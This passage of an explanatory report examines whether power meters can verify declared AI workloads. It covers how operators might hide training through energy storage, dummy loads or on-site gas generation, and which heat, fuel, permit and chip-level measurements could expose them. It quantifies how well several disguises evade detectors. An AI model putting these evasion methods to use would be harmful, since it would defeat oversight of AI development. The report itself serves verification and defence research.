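where $h$ is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up. Its energy per operation lies between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy per operation for the hidden work. The second term is the limit set by the machine's free time, and $\gamma$ is how many times faster the machine runs the hidden work's number format than the declared one.

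For example, suppose declared work takes up half the machine and uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 1 unit per operation. The energy limit is then 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) / 1 = 0.25, so the operator could use a quarter of the machine's capacity for hidden work without a battery.

Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst-case limit of 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work in a simpler number format runs faster. This limit assumes that every condition favours the operator, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 while matching the energy of honest work. With much more information, such as the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the verifier could reduce the limit to 0.059, which would still allow about 22 days of hidden computing at full capacity per year.

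The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm. If the operator invented some of the customer requests, the energy set aside for them would also be available for hidden work.

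## On-site generation and the traces left outside the meter

A generator behind the meter can hide the example facility's extra 41 MW, which storage can't do. Suppose the facility trains at full speed, averaging 91 MW, and its operator wants the grid meter to show the declared inference load of 35 to 65 MW. The generator has to supply the difference, which varies between 26 and 56 MW over the day and never changes by more than 0.07 MW a minute. This also produces the daily swing at the meter, which would otherwise take 115 MWh of storage. If demand at genuine inference sites unexpectedly drops by 10 MW for six hours, the operator can match the drop by turning the generator up, without using stored energy.

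The training cycle is still visible in the trace, however. Grid power still swings by 30 MW every second, and because the average is lower, that swing is now 60% of the average, up from 33%.

### What a renewable supply can hide in a home

In *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device*, Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor calculated how much information a home with its own renewable supply must leak. To isolate the effect of generation, they let the battery store only renewable energy and ruled out wasting grid energy. The meter reading $Y$ therefore lies between zero and the load $X$. They also assumed that load and generation each vary independently from one reading to the next.

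With an unlimited battery, the timing of generation stops mattering and only its average $\bar P_E$ counts. The minimum leakage is then

$$\min_{P(y\mid x)} I(X;Y)\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[X-Y]\le \bar P_E,\qquad 0\le X-Y\le \hat P$$

where $\hat P$ is the most the battery can deliver in one step. Without a battery, the home has to use each unit of generation in the step in which it arrives.

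If the home uses one unit with probability $q$ and generates one with probability $p$, the minimum leakage has a short formula in each case. With an unlimited battery it is

$$p\log_2 p-q\log_2 q-(1-q+p)\log_2(1-q+p)$$

bits per reading as long as $p\le q$, and zero beyond that. Without a battery it is $H_2(1-q+qp)-q\,H_2(p)$, where $H_2$ is again the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. If the utility also knows how much the home generates at each step, the leakage without a battery rises to $(1-p)H_2(q)$. The table gives the results for a home that uses a unit half the time.

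| Average generation per reading | Unlimited battery (bits) | No battery (bits) | No battery, utility knows the generation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Leakage reaches zero in the second column once the home generates as much energy as it uses, because the meter can then read zero all the time. A utility can often estimate a solar panel's output from the weather, the panel's specifications and other panels nearby. That estimate doesn't help the utility if the home has an unlimited battery, because when the home uses energy then no longer depends on when the energy arrives.

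A home that generates more energy needs more storage because more of the energy arrives when the home doesn't need it. If a home uses its own energy whenever it can and generates 0.25 units per reading, a one-unit battery lets it use 88% of what it generates. At 0.5 units per reading, this home needs a three-unit battery to use the same share. Once generation exceeds the load, the home needs less storage again because the surplus keeps even a small battery charged. At 0.75 units per reading, this home takes only 6% of its energy from the grid with a one-unit battery.

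Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2015) acknowledged in *Smart Meter Privacy with an Energy Harvesting Device and Instantaneous Power Constraints* that a solar panel's output is not independent from one time step to the next, since it depends on the time of day and the season. Among 351 Texas homes in the later paper's data, panels produced nothing 49% of the time, and a battery that makes up for this has to last through the night.

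### Data centers with their own gas plants

Gas generators can run at night, and most data centers that plan their own power supply have chosen gas. S&P Global reported in May 2026 that more than 80% of announced on-site generation would use gas. The main motive for generating on site is speed, because a grid connection in northern Virginia can take up to seven years.

By October 2026, US developers had announced more than 100 GW of on-site plants, according to Thomas (2026) in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own*. Most of this capacity has not been built. In June, Thomas had counted about 2 GW in operation in *Bypassing the Grid*, and that figure had nearly doubled by October. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count only binding equipment orders, which totaled 75 GW in September.

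The largest operating example in the June count is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had 1,498 MW of gas turbines running for its Colossus 1 and 2 data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 is a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is on the other side, in Southaven. Mississippi let the turbines there run for up to 12 months without an air permit because they counted as temporary. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

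The grid meter reading at a site with its own generation depends on how the operator connects the site. As Holbrook and colleagues explain, a 1,000 MW data center with 250 MW of its own generation still imports 750 MW at full load. With 1,200 MW of generation, it may import nothing. In Freestone County, Texas, regulators have approved an arrangement that nets a 760 MW data center against a 1,099 MW gas plant, so the reading used for billing gives only the difference between them. A site with no grid connection has no grid meter, so a verifier would have to start with the cables from the power plant.

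### Why turbines still need a store

Fast gas turbines can change their output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, or only 0.17 to 0.33 MW a second. During the 0.3-second low phase of the training cycle, one turbine could reduce its output by at most 0.1 MW, while the example facility's load falls by 30 MW. Matching that fall within a tenth of a second would take at least 900 turbines. Even if all 41 turbines at Southaven could change output this fast, their combined output would change by only 2 to 4 MW in 0.3 seconds.

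At a grid-connected site, the grid makes up the difference and the meter records it. At an off-grid site, the generators' spinning rotors supply the difference from their kinetic energy. If the rotors hold 400 MJ, a plausible amount for a 100 MW plant, supplying the 6.3 MJ shortfall in each high phase slows them by 0.8%. On a 60 Hz system, the frequency would swing by about 0.5 Hz every second. A frequency meter plugged into any wall socket on the same circuit could record the training cycle.

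A small, high-power energy store solves this problem, as it does with grid power. Operators also need batteries for slower changes, because gas generators often take a minute or longer to ramp up, according to Campbell and Miller in *Why are batteries becoming essential for AI data center load management?*. Storage next to a gas plant is therefore ordinary engineering. The gas plant itself is also ordinary in Ireland, which has required on-site or nearby generation for data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more since December 2025, according to Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) in *From Grid to Chip*.

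If an on-site generator fails, the load it was hiding can appear at the meter. At the example facility, the metered load would jump from about 50 to 91 MW. Covering the gap for the ten minutes it takes to start a spare generator would require 6.8 MWh of storage.

### Following the energy

Electricity that a generator keeps off the grid meter still comes from fuel and still turns into heat. Over a day, the heat leaving a site equals the electricity it imports plus the energy in the fuel it burns, minus any electricity it exports. The table applies this to the example facility, ignoring the power used for cooling and assuming that the generator turns 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

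| Workload and disguise | Grid meter (MW) | Fuel burned (MW) | Heat from computers and dummy loads (MW) | Heat from the whole site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Inference with a dummy load | 91 | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Training | 91 | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Training with a generator | 50 | 117 | 91 | 167 |

The generator makes training look like inference at the grid meter, but the site gives off more than three times as much heat as an inference site with the same meter readings. Most of the extra heat comes from the generator's exhaust and engine cooling.

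A dummy load, by contrast, leaves no such discrepancy. Throwaway computation heats the building as much as useful computation does, so measuring heat can't reveal inference that a dummy load has disguised as training. Storage changes the long-run heat only through its losses, which the meter also records.

The fuel is hard to conceal. Generating 41 MW around the clock takes about 280,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day and releases about 570 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Without a pipeline, the operator would need roughly 23 truckloads of compressed gas a day, at 12,000 cubic meters each. A verifier with access to the gas meter could estimate the electricity generated. If the verifier knew only that the plant's efficiency was between 33% and 37%, the estimate would range from 39 to 43 MW, which is precise enough for the verifier to notice that 41 MW of load is missing from the grid reading.

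Solar panels need no fuel and emit no exhaust, but they take up space. Supplying an average of 41 MW would require about 160 MW of panels if they averaged a quarter of their rated power. At two hectares per megawatt, they would cover more than three square kilometers. The facility would also need about 570 MWh of storage to cover 14 hours of darkness. Satellite images would show the panels, and an observer could roughly estimate their output from the weather.

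### What records and images reveal about real sites

Much of what outsiders know about these power plants comes from air permits, which often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out. Thomas combined these permits with company and utility filings and high-resolution satellite images. BloombergNEF also used permits, along with news reports and company announcements, for a worldwide count described in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

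Images can be detailed enough for a viewer to count machines. In May 2026, they showed 18 of the 32 engines planned for the first phase of a data center in New Albany, Ohio. An August image showed four finished blocks of gas engines at a site in West Jordan, Utah. Thomas lists the site among the country's largest operating plants of this kind, though it had received almost no media attention.

Counting generators doesn't show how much electricity they produce. In one of Holbrook and colleagues' examples, 1,200 MW of generators serve a 1,000 MW data center, so adding up their rated power overstates the load by 20%. An infrared image can distinguish running generators from idle ones, but it gives only a rough idea of their output, and only for the moment it was taken.

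Permits mostly set upper limits as well. American regulators look at a plant's potential to emit, meaning what it would release if it ran at full power all year. A typical gas plant faces a full federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. Some operators accept a binding limit on fuel or running hours to stay below that threshold, and a verifier can use the limit to bound the plant's output. For example, a 56 MW generator limited to 4,000 hours a year could produce at most 224 GWh, less than the 359 GWh needed to hide 41 MW all year. It could still hide a 90-day training run at 41 MW, which needs only 89 GWh.

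Not finding a permit is weaker evidence than finding one. Portable piston engines that stay on a site for under 12 months fall outside the normal permit system, so they could power a 90-day run without a normal permit. The Southaven turbines ran under a state exemption, which opponents are challenging in federal court. A search of only Tennessee's records for Colossus 2 would also have missed its power plant, which is in Mississippi.

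Fuel supply also leaves a public record. On earnings calls in April and May 2026, pipeline companies announced deals to supply data centers' gas plants, according to S&P Global. New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant for the 2.45 GW plant of Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. These records can show that a plant exists and roughly how large it is, but data on daily deliveries would have to come from the operator or the gas supplier.

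Cooling equipment and transformers give similar upper limits, because engineers size them for the worst case. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled a training site with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Its power system is designed for a peak of about 131 MW, which includes cooling on hot days and a safety margin. They assume an eight-chip machine draws 7.3 kW on average, so the computers would draw 91 MW. An estimate of the computing load based on the equipment alone could therefore be 44% too high, and it wouldn't show whether the site was running at 91 MW or 50 MW.

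Equipment is more informative when it doesn't match the declaration. If a site declares 50 MW of inference but runs 50 MW of generators all year and has cooling for twice its declared load, the operator needs to explain the mismatch. There may be an innocent reason, such as planned expansion or a contract to sell power, and fuel or heat measurements could check it.

### When heat and the meter disagree

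Data centers that rent space to several customers often use power meters to estimate heat. In *Heat Behind the Meter*, Shao, Islam and Ren showed how this can fail. In their example, a server draws 200 W through the meter and another 100 W from a battery built into its power supply, so it gives off 300 W of heat. They worried that a hostile customer could use this method to overload the shared cooling system without exceeding its contracted power. In simulations of a small 8 kW data center, an attacker renting 10% of the capacity caused thermal emergencies for more than 3% of the year.

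A battery can make a server's heat exceed its metered energy only until the battery runs down. While the battery recharges, the meter records more energy than the server gives off as heat, and over a full cycle the two totals match. If the heat exceeds the metered energy for weeks, the extra energy must come from a generator or another unmetered supply.

Temperature alone isn't enough to measure heat. The heat that air or water carries away is

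$$Q=\dot m\,c\,\Delta T$$

where $\dot m$ is the mass flow per second, $c$ the heat capacity and $\Delta T$ the rise in temperature. At an airflow of 25 liters a second, a 300 W server warms the air by about 10 °C. If its fans move twice as much air, the rise is only 5 °C, the same as for a 150 W server at the original airflow. Shao and colleagues therefore warn that inlet and outlet thermometers can't reliably locate the extra heat without airflow meters.

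At the example facility, a cooling loop whose water warms by 10 °C has to carry about 2.2 tonnes of water a second during training and 1.2 tonnes during inference. If the flow and the temperature rise are each measured to within 3%, the heat estimate is accurate to about 4%, or 4 MW during training, which is easily accurate enough to detect a missing 41 MW.

The same measurement cannot detect the training cycle. The 6.3 MJ that the load gains and loses each second would change the temperature of 100 tonnes of cooling water by only 0.015 °C, and the metal in the servers and pipes would smooth out even that small change.

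### Where to put the meter

To recover the training cycle, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a power meter between the store and the chips, where the load is not yet smooth. The verifier can instead meter the store itself, since a store that cancels the cycle has to charge and discharge in time with it.

At the example facility, the meter on the energy store would show the full 30 MW swing of the training cycle, without the 91 MW background. If the verifier also meters the generator, it can use the balance equation to calculate the combined power of the load and any dummy load.

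Neither meter placement reveals the dips if a dummy load fills them. The throwaway computation runs on the same chips as the training, so the store stays idle and a meter between it and the chips also records constant power.

Meters become harder to place as storage moves closer to the chips. If one large battery serves the whole site, a single extra meter is enough. In Newkirk and colleagues' off-grid solar designs, most of the storage is central, but a smaller part sits beside the computers in blocks of about 2 MW. The example facility would have about 50 such blocks. If the batteries were in the racks instead, the verifier would have to meter about 830 of them.

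A rack may have no convenient internal cable to meter. The capacitors in NVIDIA's newer power supplies and the batteries that Shao and colleagues describe are part of the power supply, so a meter on the incoming cable measures only the combined draw of the storage and the chips. A meter on the outgoing side has to go inside equipment that the operator owns and services. It must also measure direct current, which ordinary transformer-based clamp meters can't do. Kimpson and colleagues note that this position is closer to the chips than their method assumes. Much of the appeal of a power meter was that the verifier could keep it away from the operator's hardware.

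The verifier doesn't have to meter every rack, though. All the chips in a large training run work in step, so metering any of its racks can reveal the cycle. If half the racks are training, meters on ten racks chosen at random will miss the run about once in 1,000 attempts. If a tenth are training, the verifier must meter 44 racks to bring the chance of missing the run below 1%. This works only if the operator can't keep the run off the metered racks, for example because the verifier moves the meters without warning.

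A power cable that the verifier doesn't know about would undermine any of these arrangements. If it supplied 41 MW from a hidden generator, the known meters would still add up to a plausible total, but the cooling water would carry away 41 MW more heat than the metered power could produce.

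## Whether load hiding defeats detection by power meter

Heat measurements and extra meters help only if the operator lets the verifier past the grid connection. If the verifier has to rely on the site meter, a short argument suggests that load hiding succeeds:

1. A store that flattens the training cycle is cheap compared with the computers, and many sites have storage anyway.
2. A flat trace doesn't show what kind of work the chips are doing.
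3. The verifier has only the site meter.

If this argument is right, a verifier can't use site power to distinguish training from inference. The claim about cost mostly holds, although storage that a site installs for the grid may not be accurate enough to hide the cycle. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the verifier has only one meter, because proposals for checking AI agreements combine power readings with other evidence.

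### Finding the cycle in a site's power

Kimpson and colleagues tested detection at the site meter with simulated traces. In each trace, one large job accounted for 90% of the site's peak power, and small training and fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference, and the detector had to tell which from five minutes of readings at 20 per second. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of inference traces as training.

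Because a real training cycle speeds up and slows down, a detector that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency can lose it. One such detector found 98% of the runs whose frequency didn't drift, but only 59% when it typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy:

1. Cut the trace into overlapping 16-second frames.
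2. In each frame, measure how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stands above the typical level.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies while changing frequency as little as possible.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score is above the threshold.

The score is

$$V=\frac1N\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_{k_j,j}-\lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

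where $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency step the path occupies in frame $j$, and $L_{k_j,j}$ is the logarithm of how far that frequency stands above the typical level. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages the path from jumping between unrelated peaks.

This tracker found at least 96% of undisguised runs at every amount of drift tested, within four percentage points of the best possible test. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only a third of the runs.

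Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of rearranging the computation to hide the cycle, at 46 settings in total. The tracker still found at least 95% of the runs at 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise, mentioned earlier and tested separately, hid 73% of five-minute windows, but an all-day test still caught 87% of the runs.

That disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but the operator needs 93% more computation to reach the same training result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a language model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the increase for a frontier model could be quite different.

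The all-day test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of inference. A real site could produce more, because its inference may not resemble the simulation and other equipment can also have power cycles. On one NVIDIA A100, for example, the chip's power management caused an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. Such oscillations should matter less at a large site, because the chips' power controllers aren't synchronized.

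Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding training from a power meter is expensive, but their evidence supports this only for operators who hide it by changing the computation. With 93% more computation, a 90-day run at the example facility would take 174 days. An energy store that flattens the load would cost about 1% as much as the computers and wouldn't slow the run, but neither these simulations nor the other 2026 detection tests described below included one.

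### How flat the trace has to be

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply path that suppresses a band of frequencies near the training cycle, which is the closest they came to modeling such a store. Removing half of the signal at the center of the band lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% to 100% of it roughly halved detection, to between 45% and 63%. The band was fixed, so runs with a faster or slower cycle probably remained visible. A store can follow the load at any frequency, so it could hide the load better.

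Storage installed for the grid hides the load less thoroughly. At the example facility, a filter like EasyRider's would leave a one-second component of about 0.25 MW. The tracker could probably still find this component because it compares each frequency with its neighbors. The filter weakens the cycle and the load's other fluctuations at nearby frequencies by similar factors, so the cycle still stands out unless the meter's own noise masks it.

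Kimpson and colleagues assumed meter noise of about 0.5% of the average reading, which would be 0.46 MW at the example facility. With 320 readings in a 16-second frame, the standard error of a fitted sine wave is

$$0.46\ \text{MW}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{320}}\approx 0.036\ \text{MW}$$

so the remaining component is about seven times the standard error in a single frame. Cycles of varying length would weaken it somewhat. To bring it down to the level of the noise, a store would have to remove about 99.8% of the original cycle. Hiding it from a verifier who combines many frames would take more accuracy still.

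An energy store built for hiding could probably make the power draw extremely flat, or add enough irregular fluctuation to mask the remaining variation. But an operator who only wants to satisfy the grid has little reason to do either. Extreme flatness might therefore be a warning sign, though a weak one, since some engineers aim for constant grid power anyway.

### What total energy reveals

The tracker would find nothing in a perfectly flat trace, because it looks only for a cycle. The verifier would then have to compare the trace's average and daily pattern with the declared work, which requires some knowledge of customer demand.

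Total energy is harder to disguise with a store than the shape of the power trace is. If the verifier knew only that the example facility's store lost between 5% and 15% of the 6.3 MW passing through it, the uncertainty would be about 0.6 MW, or less than 1% of the training load. The verifier could therefore ignore the store and try to estimate the amount of computation from the total energy.

The limit on hidden computation that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from total energy is loose because the energy per operation varies widely. On NVIDIA A100 chips, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because some number formats need much more energy than others. Even within the 16-bit format they treated as the declared format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data and memory access.

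The table shows how the limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. The limit is again a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared format, and each row adds to the knowledge and assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit on hidden computation |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
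| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers they measured | 0.071 |
| Chips stay in use, so their overhead power varies less | 0.059 |

The first limit is pessimistic because the lowest-energy hidden operations Kimpson and colleagues measured were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful. Real language-model layers in the same format used about five times as much energy per operation. Putting that figure into their formula, without rerunning any workloads, lowers the limit from 1.16 to about 0.40.

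Rerunning the declared work helps much less than the table suggests unless the verifier knows the chips' clock speed. Without that knowledge, the limit stays near 1, because chips use less energy per operation at lower voltages, which usually go with lower clock speeds. Kimpson and colleagues say no deployable method can yet establish the clock speed from outside. Even if the verifier knew it, a limit of 0.34 would allow the equivalent of 124 days of hidden computing at full capacity per year.

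The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is doing, so an operator who finds a more efficient way to do useful work could exceed those limits. All the figures come from individual chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a whole site. Even so, total energy complements the search for a cycle, because a store can defeat that search without changing the total much. The total is little help, though, in identifying what kind of work used the energy.

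### Readings from closer to the chips

Three other studies took readings at the chips themselves. Storage elsewhere in the rack or building would be upstream of these measurements, so it shouldn't hide the load from them. Like the site simulations, these studies tested disguises that changed the computation.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't seen before. Training was most recognizable when the chip was updating the model's parameters.

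They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four different ways. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would lengthen a 90-day run to between 125 and 293 days. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked specifically for the parameter update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

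The probe took 10 million readings a second, though accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256. That still left about 39,000 readings a second, so the result is weak evidence of what a site meter could do. They used only one chip, and other disguises might work better.

Chips also report their own power, temperature, memory use and other activity. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

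Twenty families of disguise were developed over five rounds, and the classifier was retrained after each round. It caught an average of 92.2% of disguised training from families it hadn't seen. The lowest rate was 43%, against an evader who had full access to an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, although no test used more than eight chips.

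These results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware and a secure way to send the readings. Forging the data would be a more direct way for that operator to disguise a load than using a battery.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that energy is a basic constraint on evasion. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, and therefore more energy. That limits how much training fits into an energy budget, but it doesn't identify training by itself, because an operator could train on a third as much text and use about the same energy as inference.

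### Checking power against the declared work

Most of these detectors learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tested a check that learns only the declared work and flags anything else. The verifier doesn't have to predict how an operator might disguise training, and disguised training passes only if it resembles the declared work.

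Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current drawn by one H200 GPU running a small language model, along with periods of idling and work unrelated to AI. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways that were not used to develop the check.

The check also had to find 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. It detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, but in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began.

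The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that was inference, and the rest was idling. There were no false alarms during inference, but the sample was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. With one sensor per chip at a large site, even a much lower rate would give inspectors many false alarms to investigate.

An incomplete record of the declared work can cause constant false alarms. When Kimpson left idling out of the record, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip idled. The verifier would notice these alarms. A corrupted record is more dangerous, because an operator who trains while the verifier is recording the declared work can make the check miss hidden training without causing any false alarms.

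The verifier therefore has to witness the recordings and later test the check with known examples of training. The recordings should also cover several days, because in one exploratory test, a check based on about four minutes of recorded inference flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson used one model on one chip, and a commercial service would have far more kinds of work to record.

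A verifier could try the same approach at the site meter by recording declared inference while the site's smoothing equipment is running. To pass as inference, flattened training would then have to match that recording as well as lack a cycle. If the storage also flattened the inference load, the two loads might differ only in average power. None of these studies tried this.

An alarm from such a check means only that the chip is doing undeclared work. In Kimpson's tests, work unrelated to AI set off the alarm as readily as training did. The verifier would need another way to identify the work.

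### The role of power meters in verification proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Five of the proposals include monitoring power consumption to find undeclared sites. Energy storage does little to defeat this monitoring, because it leaves average consumption almost unchanged. To hide an entire site, an operator would need to give it its own power supply or keep it small enough to pass for an ordinary building.

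Four of the eight proposals include measuring declared chips from outside, which can involve power readings. All four also include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and checks built into the chips, so the assumption that the verifier has only a site meter doesn't fit them. It may fit an early or weak agreement in which operators refuse further access.

Koopmanschap and Barten also describe a fallback for when other checks leave doubt, in which the operator turns the chips off and the verifier makes sure they stay off. A power meter can help with this even if the site has a large battery. The 115 MWh battery that could flatten the example facility's daily swing would power full-scale training for only 76 minutes. The verifier would still have to rule out on-site generation.

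*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for declared sites. Power meters belong to the layer of sensors outside the chips. The other five are security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

They would use power meters to help check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at a site. One method counts the hours during which chips are active and compares them with the hours the declared work should have taken:

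$$\text{chip-hours accounted for}=\frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour}\times\text{utilization}}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work can achieve. If all 60,000 chips in the example facility are active, they provide 1.44 million chip-hours a day. If the declared inference would need only 0.8 million chip-hours at the highest plausible utilization, the operator has to explain the other 0.64 million. Flattening the site's power doesn't help the operator, because it doesn't reduce the number of active chips.

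An honest operator might also have trouble explaining the gap. Baker and colleagues say utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest the verifier could help honest operators run their work more efficiently, or use a more realistic estimate of what is achievable.

Another method estimates the number of operations from power readings. Energy storage has little effect on this estimate either, but the large range in energy per operation does affect it. A dummy load leaves the operator with more to explain, because the extra energy looks like more computation.

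The remaining method from Baker and colleagues compares each server's power pattern with the pattern expected from its declared work. Flattening threatens this method more directly than the others. They suggest measuring power at the unit that feeds each server, which would be downstream of a site battery, though storage inside the server's power supply could still hide the pattern. They list forged patterns as an unsolved problem and say operators could probably get around the sensor-based layers until much more research and testing is done.

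Scher and Thiergart (2024) were also cautious about power readings in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assumed that the evader might be a well-resourced state, and judged that identifying work from power consumption would probably be difficult. They thought it would be more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code and could record examples of known work, similar to what Kimpson later tested.

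They saw more promise in limiting the connections between chips. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links within each group but only slow links to the outside. The outside links could carry text for inference but would be too slow to exchange the gradients of a large training run efficiently. Batteries can't get around this limit, but better methods for training over slow links might.

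The verifier could also rerun parts of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. This can show that the work would have produced the declared results. The verifier would still have to account for the rest of the site's computing capacity, but would no longer rely only on the operator's description of the work.

Power smoothing also doesn't prevent employees from reporting a violation, and Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects often involve hundreds who might. Hiding the cycle adds to the number who might know something, because engineers have to build and maintain an energy store far more accurate than the grid requires.

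### Honest reasons for smoothing and secrecy

If every large training site had energy storage and half of all inference sites did too, finding storage at a site would only double the odds that it was used for training. If smoothing became standard at both kinds of site, its presence would provide no evidence of training.

An agreement could instead require operators to declare their smoothing equipment and let the verifier meter it, since the power flowing in and out of an energy store would reveal the training cycle. An operator who installed the store only to meet grid requirements could accept the meter and still smooth its load.

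Turning the energy storage off for a few minutes would be simpler, but the operator could pause training first. Without the storage, the site might also break its grid limits.

Dummy loads are harder to account for. If a site declares that it uses 9 MW for throwaway computation, the verifier has to check that the results are thrown away. A power meter can't show this, because useful operations can draw the same power.

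Operators also have legitimate reasons to limit what a meter reveals. Readings taken close to the chips can expose the models themselves as well as business activity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure or even the parameters of AI models from physical signals such as magnetic fields. Honest operators may therefore be most reluctant to provide the readings from which a load is hardest to hide.

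Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the readings on site, where inspectors would examine them under the operator's supervision. The operator could also open a random sample of the meters to check for hidden functions. Slower meters would also reveal less about the model. A few readings a second from a meter on the energy store should be enough to show the training cycle, and would expose far less than a probe on a chip's power cable that takes 10 million a second.
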